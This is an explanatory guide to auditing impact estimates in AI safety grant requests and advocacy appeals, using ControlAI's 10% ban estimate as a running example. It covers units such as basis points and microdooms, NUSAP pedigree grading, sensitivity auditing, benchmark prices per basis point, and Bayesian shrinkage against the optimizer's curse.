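# Auditing impact estimates in AI safety funding requests and advocacy proposals

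## What impact estimates are and why they appear in funding requests

An impact estimate is a number for how much good a project will do, or how much risk it will remove, often per dollar. People who raise money to reduce the dangers of advanced AI put such numbers in grant applications, donor appeals and policy papers. A typical example comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, puts the chance of winning such a ban at about 10% if the organization has $50 million a year to spend.

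A donor who wants to check that figure can ask for the budget and compare its advertising prices with market rates. The donor can also count the lawmakers who publicly support ControlAI's campaign (120, by its own tally) and call a few of them. These checks cannot verify the 10%, because it concerns a treaty that does not exist and that other people may bring about or block whatever ControlAI does. Anyone who accepts the 10% is relying on somebody's judgment, so the donor needs to work out how good that judgment is and how much the final number depends on it.

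### Terms and units

Most impact estimates start from expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of 10 lives, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. This method appeals to people who work on extinction, where the stakes are enormous and any one project will probably fail. It is also dangerous, because few people could argue with any confidence about whether the probability is 1% or 0.1%, and using the lower figure cuts the expected value by a factor of ten.

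Impact estimates in AI safety usually concern existential risk, the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. No single project changes this risk much, so estimators use small units. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so a project that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.99% removes one basis point. A microprobability, or microdoom, is a one-in-a-million chance, so lowering the risk from 10% to 9.9999% removes one microdoom. There are 100 microdooms in a basis point.

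These units are easy to misread. Linch (2022), in *.01% Fund*, proposed a fund for projects that could each remove at least one basis point of risk if everything went well. A reader asked whether "0.01%" meant percent or percentage points, and Linch meant percentage points. If the risk is 10%, cutting it by 0.01 percent would remove only a tenth of a basis point. Another commenter pointed out that a project's estimated impact also depends on the size of other risks. Eliminating a 1% risk of a fatal pandemic lowers total risk by 100 basis points if there are no other dangers, but by only one basis point if AI separately carries a 99% chance of extinction, because total risk then falls from 99.01% to 99%. Two people who disagree about AI risk could therefore honestly report figures for the same project that differ by a factor of 100.

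The counterfactual effect of a donation is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If a donor pays for ten research fellows and another funder would have supported seven of them, the donor has added three. Raw success figures don't subtract what would have happened anyway. For example, MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers, reports that over 80% of its alumni now work full time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), but that share includes people who would have entered the field without the program.

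The marginal dollar is the next dollar given. If a charity's first million dollars paid for ten researchers and its second will pay for four, because the best candidates already have jobs, a new donor who gives the second million is paying for four researchers, not the average of seven. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, says its traditional method is to shift money between causes until an extra dollar does about the same good in each, and to fund whatever meets its bar, the lowest expected good per dollar it will accept. Its chief executive says that many of its best grants were far above the bar, but only after staff had recruited a founder or more or less built the organization themselves, and that close attention to the next dollar competes with that kind of work.

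### The chain from money to risk

Nearly every estimate in this field has the same structure. Money pays for an activity, the activity produces an output, the output changes somebody's decision, and the decision changes the risk. In ControlAI's case, donations pay for staff and advertisements, staff brief lawmakers, lawmakers sign a statement, governments negotiate a ban, and the ban makes extinction less likely. The estimator assigns a quantity or a probability to each link in this chain and multiplies them to get a single number.

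Engineers have done something similar for decades. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's analysts split a reactor accident into smaller events, gave each a probability and combined them. But this method works best when people can list the ways a system might fail before it does, and the paper argues that nobody can do this for general-purpose AI operating in open-ended environments. Advocacy campaigns have the further difficulty that their outcomes depend on politicians' decisions.

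An auditor can use a charity's records to confirm the early links in the chain, such as whether it spent the money, ran the advertisements and held the meetings. The auditor can also count outputs such as signatures, views, papers and graduates. Each of these outputs is a proxy measure, which stands in for the outcome that matters and can rise without any change in that outcome.

Decisions are hard to attribute to advocacy because the reason for a vote or a speech usually isn't public. ControlAI counts public declarations about extinction risk by lawmakers its staff had already briefed, 21 of them in the UK. This is a better metric than views, and it excludes speeches made before the briefing, but it can still include speeches that lawmakers would have made anyway.

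Nobody observes the last link. Humanity surviving the century would be consistent with a risk of 1% or 40%. A randomized trial, the standard way to settle such questions in medicine, would need many copies of the world, some with the project and some without. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, therefore rates such trials as impossible and looks for partial substitutes. A fellowship could choose some of its participants by lottery and pool several cohorts. Without a lottery, a researcher could compare applicants just above the acceptance line with those just below it. A trial of lobbying could in principle measure whether laws pass, but most projects in the field have too few cases for such a trial. Even a perfect trial of a fellowship would measure only its effect on careers, which is two links short of the risk.

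Historical data doesn't fill the gap either. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* points out that the most severe catastrophes have never happened.

### Data, models and judgment

A figure's evidential basis is the data, studies or stated reasoning that let someone else trace and recompute it. One kind is measured data, such as the price of an advertisement or the number of people who finished a course. People who disagree about a measured figure can check it by measuring again.

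The second kind is a model with stated inputs. For example, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* (2023) assumes that an ideal AI safety workforce would be 100,000 people, that building it would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points, and that returns diminish as the field grows. From these inputs, it estimates the value of one more career at 49 microprobabilities. Spreading the 20 points evenly over 100,000 people would give only two microprobabilities each, so most of the 49 comes from the assumption that early recruits matter far more than late ones. A reader who doubts that assumption knows what to dispute. The paper fairly describes its models as "extremely naive and simple", and that simplicity makes them easy to check.

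An estimate can state its inputs and still rely on guesses. NunoSempere divides all the money available for reducing existential risk ($3 billion to $15 billion) by all the risk there is to remove (7% to 30%) and gets about $5.4 million per basis point, a price at which funders should be eager to pay for risk reduction. The calculation is transparent, but NunoSempere calls the 7% to 30% range subjective. A second model in the same essay, for technical AI safety research, gives a range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with the top nearly 700 times the bottom.

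Wide ranges like that at least make the uncertainty visible, and there is a standard way to produce them. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends asking specialists for probabilities where data are sparse, then running a Monte Carlo simulation. Each input becomes a range of possible values instead of a single number, and a computer draws from those ranges thousands of times and counts how often each result comes up. The paper describes this as compensating for scarce data, which overstates what simulation does. It shows how uncertain the answer is given the inputs, but adds no information about whether the inputs are right.

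It also can't show whether the model itself is sound. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that an expert's calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it holds. If a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, the chance of a mistake is a million times the calculated figure. The paper's test case was official risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, but estimates in microprobabilities have a similar weakness. The chance that a simple workforce model is badly wrong is much greater than 49 in a million, so the second digit is not reliable, and the first probably isn't either.

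The third kind is unaided judgment. A footnote to ControlAI's appeal attributes its probabilities mostly to "gut feeling" and lists the barriers its staff considered. Linch's proposal also gave a price, $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Six months later, Linch added a note calling those numbers off-the-cuff and expressing worry that other people would build on them. NunoSempere mentions one such case, an unpublished set of price estimates for much of the effective altruism movement, whose author worked backward from Linch's figure. A reader who found both might think they confirmed each other independently.

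All three kinds are legitimate if each estimate is labeled with its kind. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2019), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, compared 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard and concluded that there is no uniquely best way to quantify existential risk. Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modeling is. A funder who has to decide this month can reasonably use an informed guess, provided it isn't presented as a measurement.

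### Who makes these estimates and who reads them

Nonprofits make impact estimates to justify their budgets, donors make them to persuade other donors, and academics make them to argue that governments should spend more on preventing catastrophes. Some people make them to choose a career. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* combines assumptions about AI risk, tractability, the population at stake and how easily someone else would fill the job. It estimates that an early-career researcher's work is worth a few million dollars a year, in units based on the work of the charity evaluator GiveWell, but presents this result only to show what one set of skeptical assumptions implies.

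Linch's proposal argues for asking all applicants to estimate their impact. Linch complained that grant proposals in the field rarely had a clear story about how they would reduce existential risk, and never had a number for how much they would reduce it if things went extremely well. Linch argued that having to supply a number gives people a target and discourages them from settling for mediocre projects. One objection was that applicants would write bad models and the fund would end up crediting itself with saving "like 10 Earths". Linch replied that funders already favor projects whose impact someone has overestimated, but nobody can see this happening when the case is made in prose.

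That reply has some merit, but it assumes the numbers can be informative. One commenter doubted that anyone could quantify a change of one percentage point, much less a hundredth of one, and asked for figures on existing projects. Linch had none available, and six months after publication had no plans to start the fund. NunoSempere, who has done a lot of this work, concedes that estimators who follow the chain far enough end up quantifying personal beliefs rather than practicing science. They may fail to convince anyone else, and at some point may stop trusting the result themselves. NunoSempere still recommends estimating intermediate outputs and using rough thresholds to reject hopeless projects, and gives direct estimates of risk reduction a "maybe".

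Readers of funding requests include professional grantmakers and, increasingly, newly rich individuals. Many of these new donors work at the AI company Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the company's close ties to effective altruism, a movement that urges people to give where a dollar does the most measurable good. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.) People with that background expect a number, and they may have little else to go on. *We're building grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) describes a public database being built for donors with $100,000 to $10 million or more to give. It reports that each new funder has to gather the same information from scratch because experienced grantmakers' views stay in private conversations.

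### The money involved

AI safety philanthropy grew very fast in 2026. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. It recently granted $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organization.

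The best source for the field as a whole is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, updated on November 1. Its figures make a fair first exercise in auditing because the basis for them varies widely.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the 2026 figure rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | The funder's own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate; no grantee list published |
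| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | A target in hiring materials since taken down |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The funder's ceiling for all its focus areas |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | A plan in a job posting |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Published recommendations from its main round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | The organization's forecast for its first round |
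| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Private communications |

Five smaller funders bring the total to roughly $1.85 billion, compared with about $570 million in 2025. The total includes some dollars twice because these funders also give through one another, though Manifund doubts that this changes the overall picture. The bulletin lists the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff, which works out to about $13 million for each person to grant in a year. Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, and it now approves a typical grant with one signature besides the investigator's.

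More funding may be coming. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The article also cites a calculation by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading US AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. That money would go to all kinds of causes, including global health and animal welfare, and some of it may be delayed or never given. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, counts few technology executives who have "actually managed to empty the safe".

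## Tests a reviewer can apply to a figure

AI safety has one grantmaker for every $13 million, too few to rebuild every applicant's model, so it makes sense to run the quickest checks first. Tracing a number to its source may take ten minutes and can be enough to reject it. If the figure passes, the reviewer can check its units and time span, recompute it, vary the inputs, compare the result with benchmarks, and shrink it toward what is typical of similar projects. The early tests find mistakes that the estimator would usually admit to, but the later ones depend more on the reviewer's judgment, and two careful reviewers can get quite different answers.

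### Trace the number to its source

The reviewer traces each input back to a dataset, a study, an argument or somebody's guess. Some figures can't be traced that far. In 2021 Linch asked on an online forum what donors should pay to remove one basis point of existential risk, and suggested about $100 million. When a reader asked about the method, Linch described working backward from a project that people had recently come to see as worth funding. Another reader asked for the source and Linch declined to give it, so nobody else can recompute the figure, though it may be sensible.

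Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz designed NUSAP (numeral, unit, spread, assessment, pedigree), a scheme for recording what a reviewer finds when tracing a figure. *Assessing and Communicating Data Quality in Policy-Relevant Research* (Costanza, Funtowicz and Ravetz, 1992) explains that specialists know how shaky their own numbers are, but outsiders who receive a number tend to presume it is good. The numeral and unit are the figure itself, such as 49 microprobabilities per career. Spread is the margin of error. Pedigree is a record of how someone produced the number, and assessment is a reliability grade the reviewer derives from the pedigree.

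Spread and grade are separate things. A marksman with a faulty sight can put every shot in a tight cluster well away from the bullseye, and an estimate can likewise have a narrow range and a poor grade. A Monte Carlo simulation reports only the spread. For the grade, the reviewer scores the number from 0 to 4 in three columns:

| Score | Quality of model | Quality of data | Acceptance among experts |
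|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Established theory | Experimental data | Total |
| 3 | Theoretical model | Historical or field data | High |
| 2 | Computational model | Calculated data | Medium |
| 1 | Statistical processing | Educated guesses | Low |
| 0 | Definitions or assertions | Pure guesses | None |

The grade is the sum of the scores divided by 12. Costanza and colleagues scored a forecast that the Earth would warm by 1.6°C to 4.5°C over 40 years. They gave it 2 in each column and wrote it as 3°C ± 50%, with a grade of 0.5. Most impact estimates in AI safety would get a lower grade. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* assumes that an ideal workforce would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points. A reviewer might give that assumption 0 for its model, 1 for its data and 1 for acceptance, for a grade of about 0.2.

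NUSAP also has rules for combining grades. A product takes the grade of its worst factor. If a charity has good records of what its advertisements cost (0.9) but guesses the chance that they lead to a treaty (0.1), its estimated cost per treaty gets 0.1, and better cost records cannot raise that grade. Two nearly equal estimates from independent procedures can raise a grade by up to half, but the reviewer has to establish that the procedures are independent. Costanza and colleagues describe the grade as a suggestive index, and two reviewers may well score the same input differently, but their disagreement will be about a particular cell in the table. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, includes the method in its guidance on uncertainty.

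NUSAP grades numbers. Auditing a whole model takes more, especially when somebody is using the model to win an argument. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, propose a procedure called sensitivity auditing. Their title comes from a novel in which a priest uses Latin to confuse a parishioner, and they think some models serve the same purpose. The procedure has seven rules, some of them addressed to modelers:

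1. Check whether the model is there to persuade. With enough adjustable parameters, a modeler can reach almost any conclusion.
2. Hunt for assumptions, including those that the model's users have forgotten.
3. Look for "garbage in, garbage out", which here means inputs whose uncertainty the modeler has understated to keep the output usable.
4. Find the assumptions that drive the result before a critic does.
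5. Make the model open enough for an outsider to reproduce its results.
6. Do the right sums, meaning that the model should answer the question people actually have.
7. Analyze the whole chain together, for the one result that matters.

Assumption hunting is probably the most useful of these tests to a funder. Saltelli and colleagues describe a Dutch estimate that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukemia a year, on top of about 110. A ministry had asked the national public health institute to calculate the number assuming that a known statistical association was causal. Auditors later went through the calculation with the institute's experts and found 35 assumptions, some of which the original report had not stated. The most influential assumptions had the weakest support, and the most problematic ones were hidden in figures the institute had borrowed from other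 disciplines. A charity that takes its probability of AI catastrophe from a survey has the same problem, because that figure may involve more guesswork than everything else in the charity's spreadsheet.

*When All Models Are Wrong*, a shorter version for general readers in *Issues in Science and Technology*, calls for strict transparency from anyone who bases policy on a model. Saltelli and colleagues agree but acknowledge that critics see such rules as a pretext for slowing regulators down. A small charity could make the same complaint about a funder that required documentation for every spreadsheet cell before making a $50,000 grant.

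### Check the units and the time span

Two readings of the same model can give very different estimates. A landscape analysis of ways to improve powerful institutions mentioned spending $100 million a year in its summary and referred to a period of a century in its spreadsheet. A reader tried to work out the cost of reducing existential risk. If $100 million a year for ten years removed one percentage point of risk, $1 billion would buy a reduction of 100 basis points. If the spending continued for a century for each of ten institutions, the total would be $100 billion, and each $1 billion would buy a reduction of about one basis point.

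The authors answered that the first figure was right. Their model covered a single commitment of $100 million to one institution, and the century was the period over which they counted the benefits. They said they had built the model to compare institutions and had paid less attention to the absolute numbers, which readers should take with a "super-extra-giant grain of salt". The reader replied that the figure was quite optimistic.

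A reviewer can avoid misreading a figure by writing out the full claim. It should state how much money is spent, by whom and over which years, and by how many basis points the spending lowers the risk between now and a stated date, compared with not spending it. Many published figures leave out some of these details. Linch's question gave no end date, and a commenter pointed out that its wording covered the whole future of humanity. Linch kept the wording, partly because readers disagreed about how to change it and partly because a change seemed unlikely to affect their answers much. Linch also counted as existential any catastrophe that would permanently leave Earth-originating life with less than half of its potential value. This is broader than extinction, so estimates of extinction risk aren't directly comparable with answers to Linch's question.

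Averages can also mislead. NunoSempere's simulation for technical AI safety research gives a median price of $26.7 million per basis point and a mean price of $93.8 billion. The mean is so high because the research achieves almost nothing in a few simulated cases, which makes the price per basis point enormous in those cases. The same simulation gives a mean of 0.136 basis points per $1 million, which inverts to a price of about $7.4 million per basis point. All three prices are arithmetically correct, but a donor who wants the most expected risk reduction for a fixed budget should use the mean reduction per dollar. The $93.8 billion figure would badly mislead that donor.

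### Recompute it

A reviewer can ask for the model and redo the arithmetic, which catches mistakes even in careful work. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) calculated how much a decision maker should expect to be disappointed after choosing the option with the highest estimate. Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants alerted them to an error in one of their simulations, and they published new figures in *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007). In a typical case, with three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment was 0.54 standard deviations instead of 0.22. The paper's qualitative conclusion stood, but anyone who had used the original table to correct an estimate would have made less than half the necessary correction.

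A recomputed figure can also be wrong. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, publishes a model for comparing charitable causes that includes a hypothetical AI safety "megaproject" costing at least $8 billion. A reader rebuilt that part of the model and reported a 3% chance of success, which he or she combined with other factors to estimate a reduction in existential risk of about 0.6 percentage points over the next century. Another reader pointed out that the 3% should have been 2.7%, and that this was the chance of the project having any effect, good or bad. The chance of a good effect was 70% of that, or 1.9%. The second reader also noted that the rebuilt version left out the possibility of the project backfiring.

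Saltelli and colleagues observe that researchers have little incentive to reproduce each other's models and rarely do so unless there is already a controversy. Applicants can make reproduction much easier by publishing their working files. For example, Squiggle, a programming language for uncertain quantities, was used in a replication of the claim that a donation to the politician Alex Bores was 25 times better than the alternative. But getting the same answer as the applicant confirms only that the applicant's arithmetic is correct.

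### Vary the inputs

Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs drive the result. The reviewer should vary each input in turn across its plausible range and see how far the answer moves. A cost that the charity knows to within 10% moves the answer far less than a probability that nobody knows to within a factor of ten. Halving and doubling each input is simpler, but it is not very informative when the model is one long multiplication, because halving any factor halves the answer.

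Saltelli and colleagues consider changing only one input at a time perfunctory, because it covers a tiny fraction of the possible combinations. They borrow a comparison with a scaffold of several stairs, which nobody would test by shaking one stair at a time. Suppose an estimate multiplies four inputs, each uncertain by a factor of three. Changing them one at a time never moves the answer by more than a factor of three. But if they vary independently, the typical error in the answer is a factor of nine, and if all four are three times too high, it is 81 times too high.

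*Towards a Synthesis*, which describes three case studies with NUSAP, uses a diagnostic diagram that plots each input's pedigree against its influence on the result. A reviewer should focus on inputs that have a weak pedigree and a lot of influence, and can leave weak inputs as they are if they have little influence.

Estimators have a reason to keep their ranges narrow, because an honest range can be so wide that it leaves nothing to report. The econometrician Edward Leamer, whom Saltelli and colleagues quote, proposed that the range of assumptions has to be wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions narrow enough to be useful. Few estimates of existential risk reduction could meet this standard. But a funder only has to decide whether to make a grant, so a wide range doesn't matter if every plausible combination of inputs puts the project above the funding bar. If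 the range includes values on both sides of the bar, the reviewer at least knows which input to investigate.

None of this helps if the model has the wrong structure. Saltelli and colleagues give the example of Yucca Mountain, the proposed US nuclear waste repository, whose safety model had 286 sub-models. Its analysts let the rate at which water seeps through the rock vary between 0.02 and 1 millimeter a year. Investigators then found a chlorine isotope from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the repository, which implied a rate of around three meters a year. The analysts had treated the rock as uniform, but water was probably running through cracks. They would not have found the problem by varying the seepage rate within their range, however carefully they did it. An advocacy model that treats lawmakers as persuadable one at a time could have a similar flaw if party leaders decide how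 they vote.

### Compare it with benchmarks

If the claim can be expressed as a price per basis point (a ten-thousandth of a world saved), the reviewer can compare it with published prices. The highest well-known one comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Cotra estimated that a large program would cost roughly $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion per basis point.

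| Whose figure | Price of a basis point | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere, minimum | $5.4 million | All available money divided by all the risk |
| Institutional landscape analysis | About $10 million | One commitment of $100 million to one institution |
| NunoSempere, technical AI safety | $27 million (median) | Total value of the AI safety community, shared among its members |
| Linch | $100 million; up to $300 million if urgent | Working backward from an unnamed project |
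| Rethink Priorities' megaproject | About $130 million to $330 million | A reader's recomputation: $8 billion to $20 billion for 0.6 percentage points |
| NunoSempere, maximum | About $3 billion | Wages for the largest project humanity could mount |
| Cotra | About $20 billion | $200 trillion per world saved, divided by 10,000 |

The highest price is about 3,700 times the lowest. Much of the gap exists because these people were answering different questions. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether it could spend much more on the long-term future without relying on speculative projects, so Cotra's team studied research to speed up responses to new pathogens, which seemed robust and could absorb a lot of money. Cotra considered the result conservative and thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective. NunoSempere's minimum reflects what today's donors can afford, while the maximum assumes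 that 10 million to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. If a project costs more per basis point than that maximum, its approach could not solve the problem even if all of humanity worked on it.

NunoSempere blames some inflated valuations on confusing what a thing is worth with what a buyer should pay for it. Good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to NunoSempere in better mood and productivity, but excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a donor who values humanity's survival at trillions of dollars should still buy the cheapest risk reduction available.

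The estimators also disagree about how much money can help. When a reader complained that Rethink Priorities' megaproject had too little chance of success, a defender of the model replied that if aligning AI is very hard, no amount of money may be enough, and if it is easy, it will probably happen without the extra money. Even if the difficulty is somewhere in between, somebody has to persuade companies and governments to adopt the solution. A reviewer who thinks that talented researchers are going unfunded will prefer a much lower cost estimate.

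Prices also go out of date. If ten times as much money were available, NunoSempere's minimum would rise tenfold, from $5.4 million to $54 million. AI safety funding grew so fast in 2026 that the minimum is probably already higher than $5.4 million. A reviewer who uses an old benchmark might reject projects that a better-funded field should support.

A reviewer can sanity-check a price by converting it into dollars per living person. At $20 billion per basis point, removing all existential risk would cost $200 trillion, or $25,000 for each of 8 billion people. Linch did this calculation and judged the result about five times worse than giving to the Against Malaria Foundation, counting only people alive today. At $5.4 million per basis point, the cost is under $7 a person, which is far better value than any malaria charity offers. A donor who doesn't care about future generations would therefore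 have reason to fund this work at the low end of the table but not at the high end.

The table has fewer independent prices than rows, because three of them are NunoSempere's. Linch reported that a friend had reached a similar, slightly smaller figure by dividing all available funds by all remaining risk and then adjusting for the marginal dollar. That is close to NunoSempere's method for the minimum. Linch also said that a grantmaker had given a similar number in conversation, while another respondent's answer differed by a factor of three to ten.

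NunoSempere reviewed ten ways to set a threshold and was unenthusiastic about most of them. One was to use Shapley values, which divide the credit for a joint result by averaging each contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined. This prevents three donors who were each essential to a project from each claiming all the credit. But calculating Shapley values exactly would require even more copies of the world than a randomized trial, so NunoSempere suggests reducing a claim in proportion to the number of people whose help it needed. Scoring rubrics are also weak because a project with twice the points isn't necessarily twice as good. Copying another funder's bar is not much better. NunoSempere notes that the Long-Term Future Fund spends about an hour on each grant, and that funders who all defer to one another will end up making circular judgments.

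NunoSempere proposes enthusiastically funding anything that costs less than the minimum, rejecting anything above the maximum, and comparing everything else with technical AI safety research, which can absorb more money. The comparison assumes that the AI safety community has done good overall. NunoSempere is not sure it has, because people connected to it helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and their success attracted imitators. When a claim can't be expressed as a price per basis point, a funder can ask forecasters what the project will achieve, as happened in one exercise with 18 proposals.

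### Shrink it

A figure can pass every test so far and still be too high. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, explained why in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticized donors who calculate a rough expected value for each charity and give to whichever comes out highest, because they ignore how reliable the estimates are. A diner who chose this way would pick a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars over one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. This method also gives charities a reason to announce a large number and disclose little else.

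The remedy is shrinkage, which moves a claimed figure toward what is typical. Karnofsky's example is BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers as though each had ten extra reviews at the site's average of 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three perfect reviews gets about 3.97, and one with 100 perfect reviews gets 4.88. For charities, the claim is combined with a prior, a view of how good such projects usually are and how much they vary. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, worked out the formula for Karnofsky. The best estimate is an average of the prior and the claim, weighted toward whichever is less uncertain.

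Multipliers are easiest to handle as logarithms to base 10, so that 10x becomes 1 and 100x becomes 2. The weight on the claim is then:

weight = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

Suppose an applicant claims to do 25 times as much good per dollar as the usual alternative. The reviewer thinks such projects center on 1x, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in base-10 log units. About two thirds would then fall between a third as good and three times as good as the usual alternative, and only about one in 400 would reach 25x. The reviewer also judges that the applicant's estimate has an error of 0.7 in the same units, or a factor of five. This is reasonable, because multiplying two guesses, each accurate to within a factor of three, gives almost as much error.

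The prior variance is 0.5 squared, or 0.25, and the error variance is 0.7 squared, or 0.49, so the weight is 0.25 / 0.74, or 0.34. The logarithm of 25 is 1.40. Multiplying by 0.34 gives 0.47, and converting back gives about 3x. The reviewer's 50% credence interval would run from 1.6x to 5.6x. If the applicant had much better evidence, with an error of only 0.3, the weight would rise to 0.74 and the result to about 11x. (These are medians. The averages are higher, because a few such projects would turn out to be very good.)

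The answer also depends on the prior. If the reviewer thinks that projects vary more or less than this, the same 25x claim shrinks to the following:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Error of 0.3 | Error of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.7x | 1.4x |
| 0.5 | 11x | 3x |
| 1.0 | 19x | 8.7x |

David Barry made a similar point in the comments on Karnofsky's post. He took an estimate that a health program saves a life for $100 and assumed that this placed it among the best 5% of charities. If the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, the typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the figure is about $4,500. Two evaluators who accept the same study could still disagree about whether to fund the program if they assume different spreads.

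The shape of the prior also matters. Under the bell-shaped prior Karnofsky used, sufficiently extravagant claims shrink to almost nothing. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and a claim of size X has an error as large as X, the shrunken value is X / (X² + 1), so a claim of 10 shrinks to about 0.1 and a claim of 100 to about 0.01. Toby Ord, a co-author of *Probing the Improbable*, agreed that raw estimates need shrinking but denied that bell curves, even on a log scale, suit such extreme cases. If very large effects are more common than a bell curve allows, an extraordinary claim shrinks less. Karnofsky replied that most of the argument didn't depend on the exact shape. The dispute matters for existential risk because people fund long shots in the belief that a few projects are enormously better than the rest.

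Luke Muehlhauser called the Bayesian correction for the optimizer's curse straightforward in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. A former GiveWell analyst disagreed in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). The analyst argues that the correction works well for an organization with records of both its predictions and its results, but that such records don't exist in most areas effective altruists care about. Without data, a reviewer has to make up the prior, and the analyst argues that a probability distribution can't represent ignorance. The post recommends evaluating a project with several different models and preferring work whose results donors can observe.

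Karnofsky and Amodei were closer to this position than the formula suggests. Karnofsky thought people could rarely make the adjustment well by explicit calculation, and he preferred to state an intuition openly and let others challenge it. Amodei thought the mathematics showed that raw estimates mislead, and warned that numbers on a page have a "dangerously seductive quality". Jonah S., another commenter, replied that charities may differ by many orders of magnitude and that unaided intuition often fails to register differences that large. Jonah S. therefore wanted better calculations, especially for comparing global catastrophic risks.

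A reviewer who refuses to shrink a figure is also choosing a prior, one so wide that it has no effect. That choice is hard to defend after seeing many projects disappoint. In the table above, even the most generous assumptions reduce 25x to 19x. The formula is also better than the common habit of dividing every claim by ten to be safe, which discounts a well-measured estimate as heavily as a guess. If the applicant has already discounted the figure for weak evidence, the reviewer should undo that discount before applying the formula.

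Shrinkage is more urgent when a funder has selected the figure from many. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the highest one will be too high on average, because overestimation helps an option rank first. Smith and Winkler named this problem the optimizer's curse. Ben-Haim (2019) gives a short proof in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. The difference between its estimate and its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option, which averages zero.

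The effect grows with the number of candidates. If all the options are equally good and their errors are independent, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Suppose a funder compares ten equally good projects, and the error in each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 in base-10 log units. Even if nobody exaggerates, the highest estimate will be too high by about 1.54 × 0.7, or 1.08, on average, so that project will typically look about 12 times better than it is.

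The curse is weaker when estimates share an error. If ten AI safety applicants all use the same inflated probability of catastrophe, all ten figures will be too high, but their ranking won't change. Errors specific to each applicant, such as an optimistic guess about its own influence, are the ones that distort the ranking.

Selection also favors the projects the funder knows least about. In one simulation of 30 charities, the true effects all came from the same distribution, but half of the estimates had errors four times as large as the rest. The highest estimate came from the poorly measured half 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Picking the charity with the highest estimate in the well-measured half instead saved nearly twice as many lives. Shrinking every estimate by the formula, with a weight of 0.8 for the well-measured charities and 0.2 for the others, saved even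 more.

A funder with many applicants can estimate the prior's spread instead of guessing it. Suppose the estimates for 50 applicants have a standard deviation of 0.86 in log units, and the funder puts the error at 0.7. Subtracting the error variance of 0.49 from the total of 0.74 leaves 0.25, so the projects' true impacts have a standard deviation of 0.5. This is a simple form of hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler used. *The optimizer's curse* (2026) reports that another paper applied the technique to much the same problem a year later. To find the error, the funder can have two people estimate the same projects separately and compare their estimates, though this will miss any mistake that both of them make.

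## ControlAI: a 10% chance of a global ban for $50 million a year

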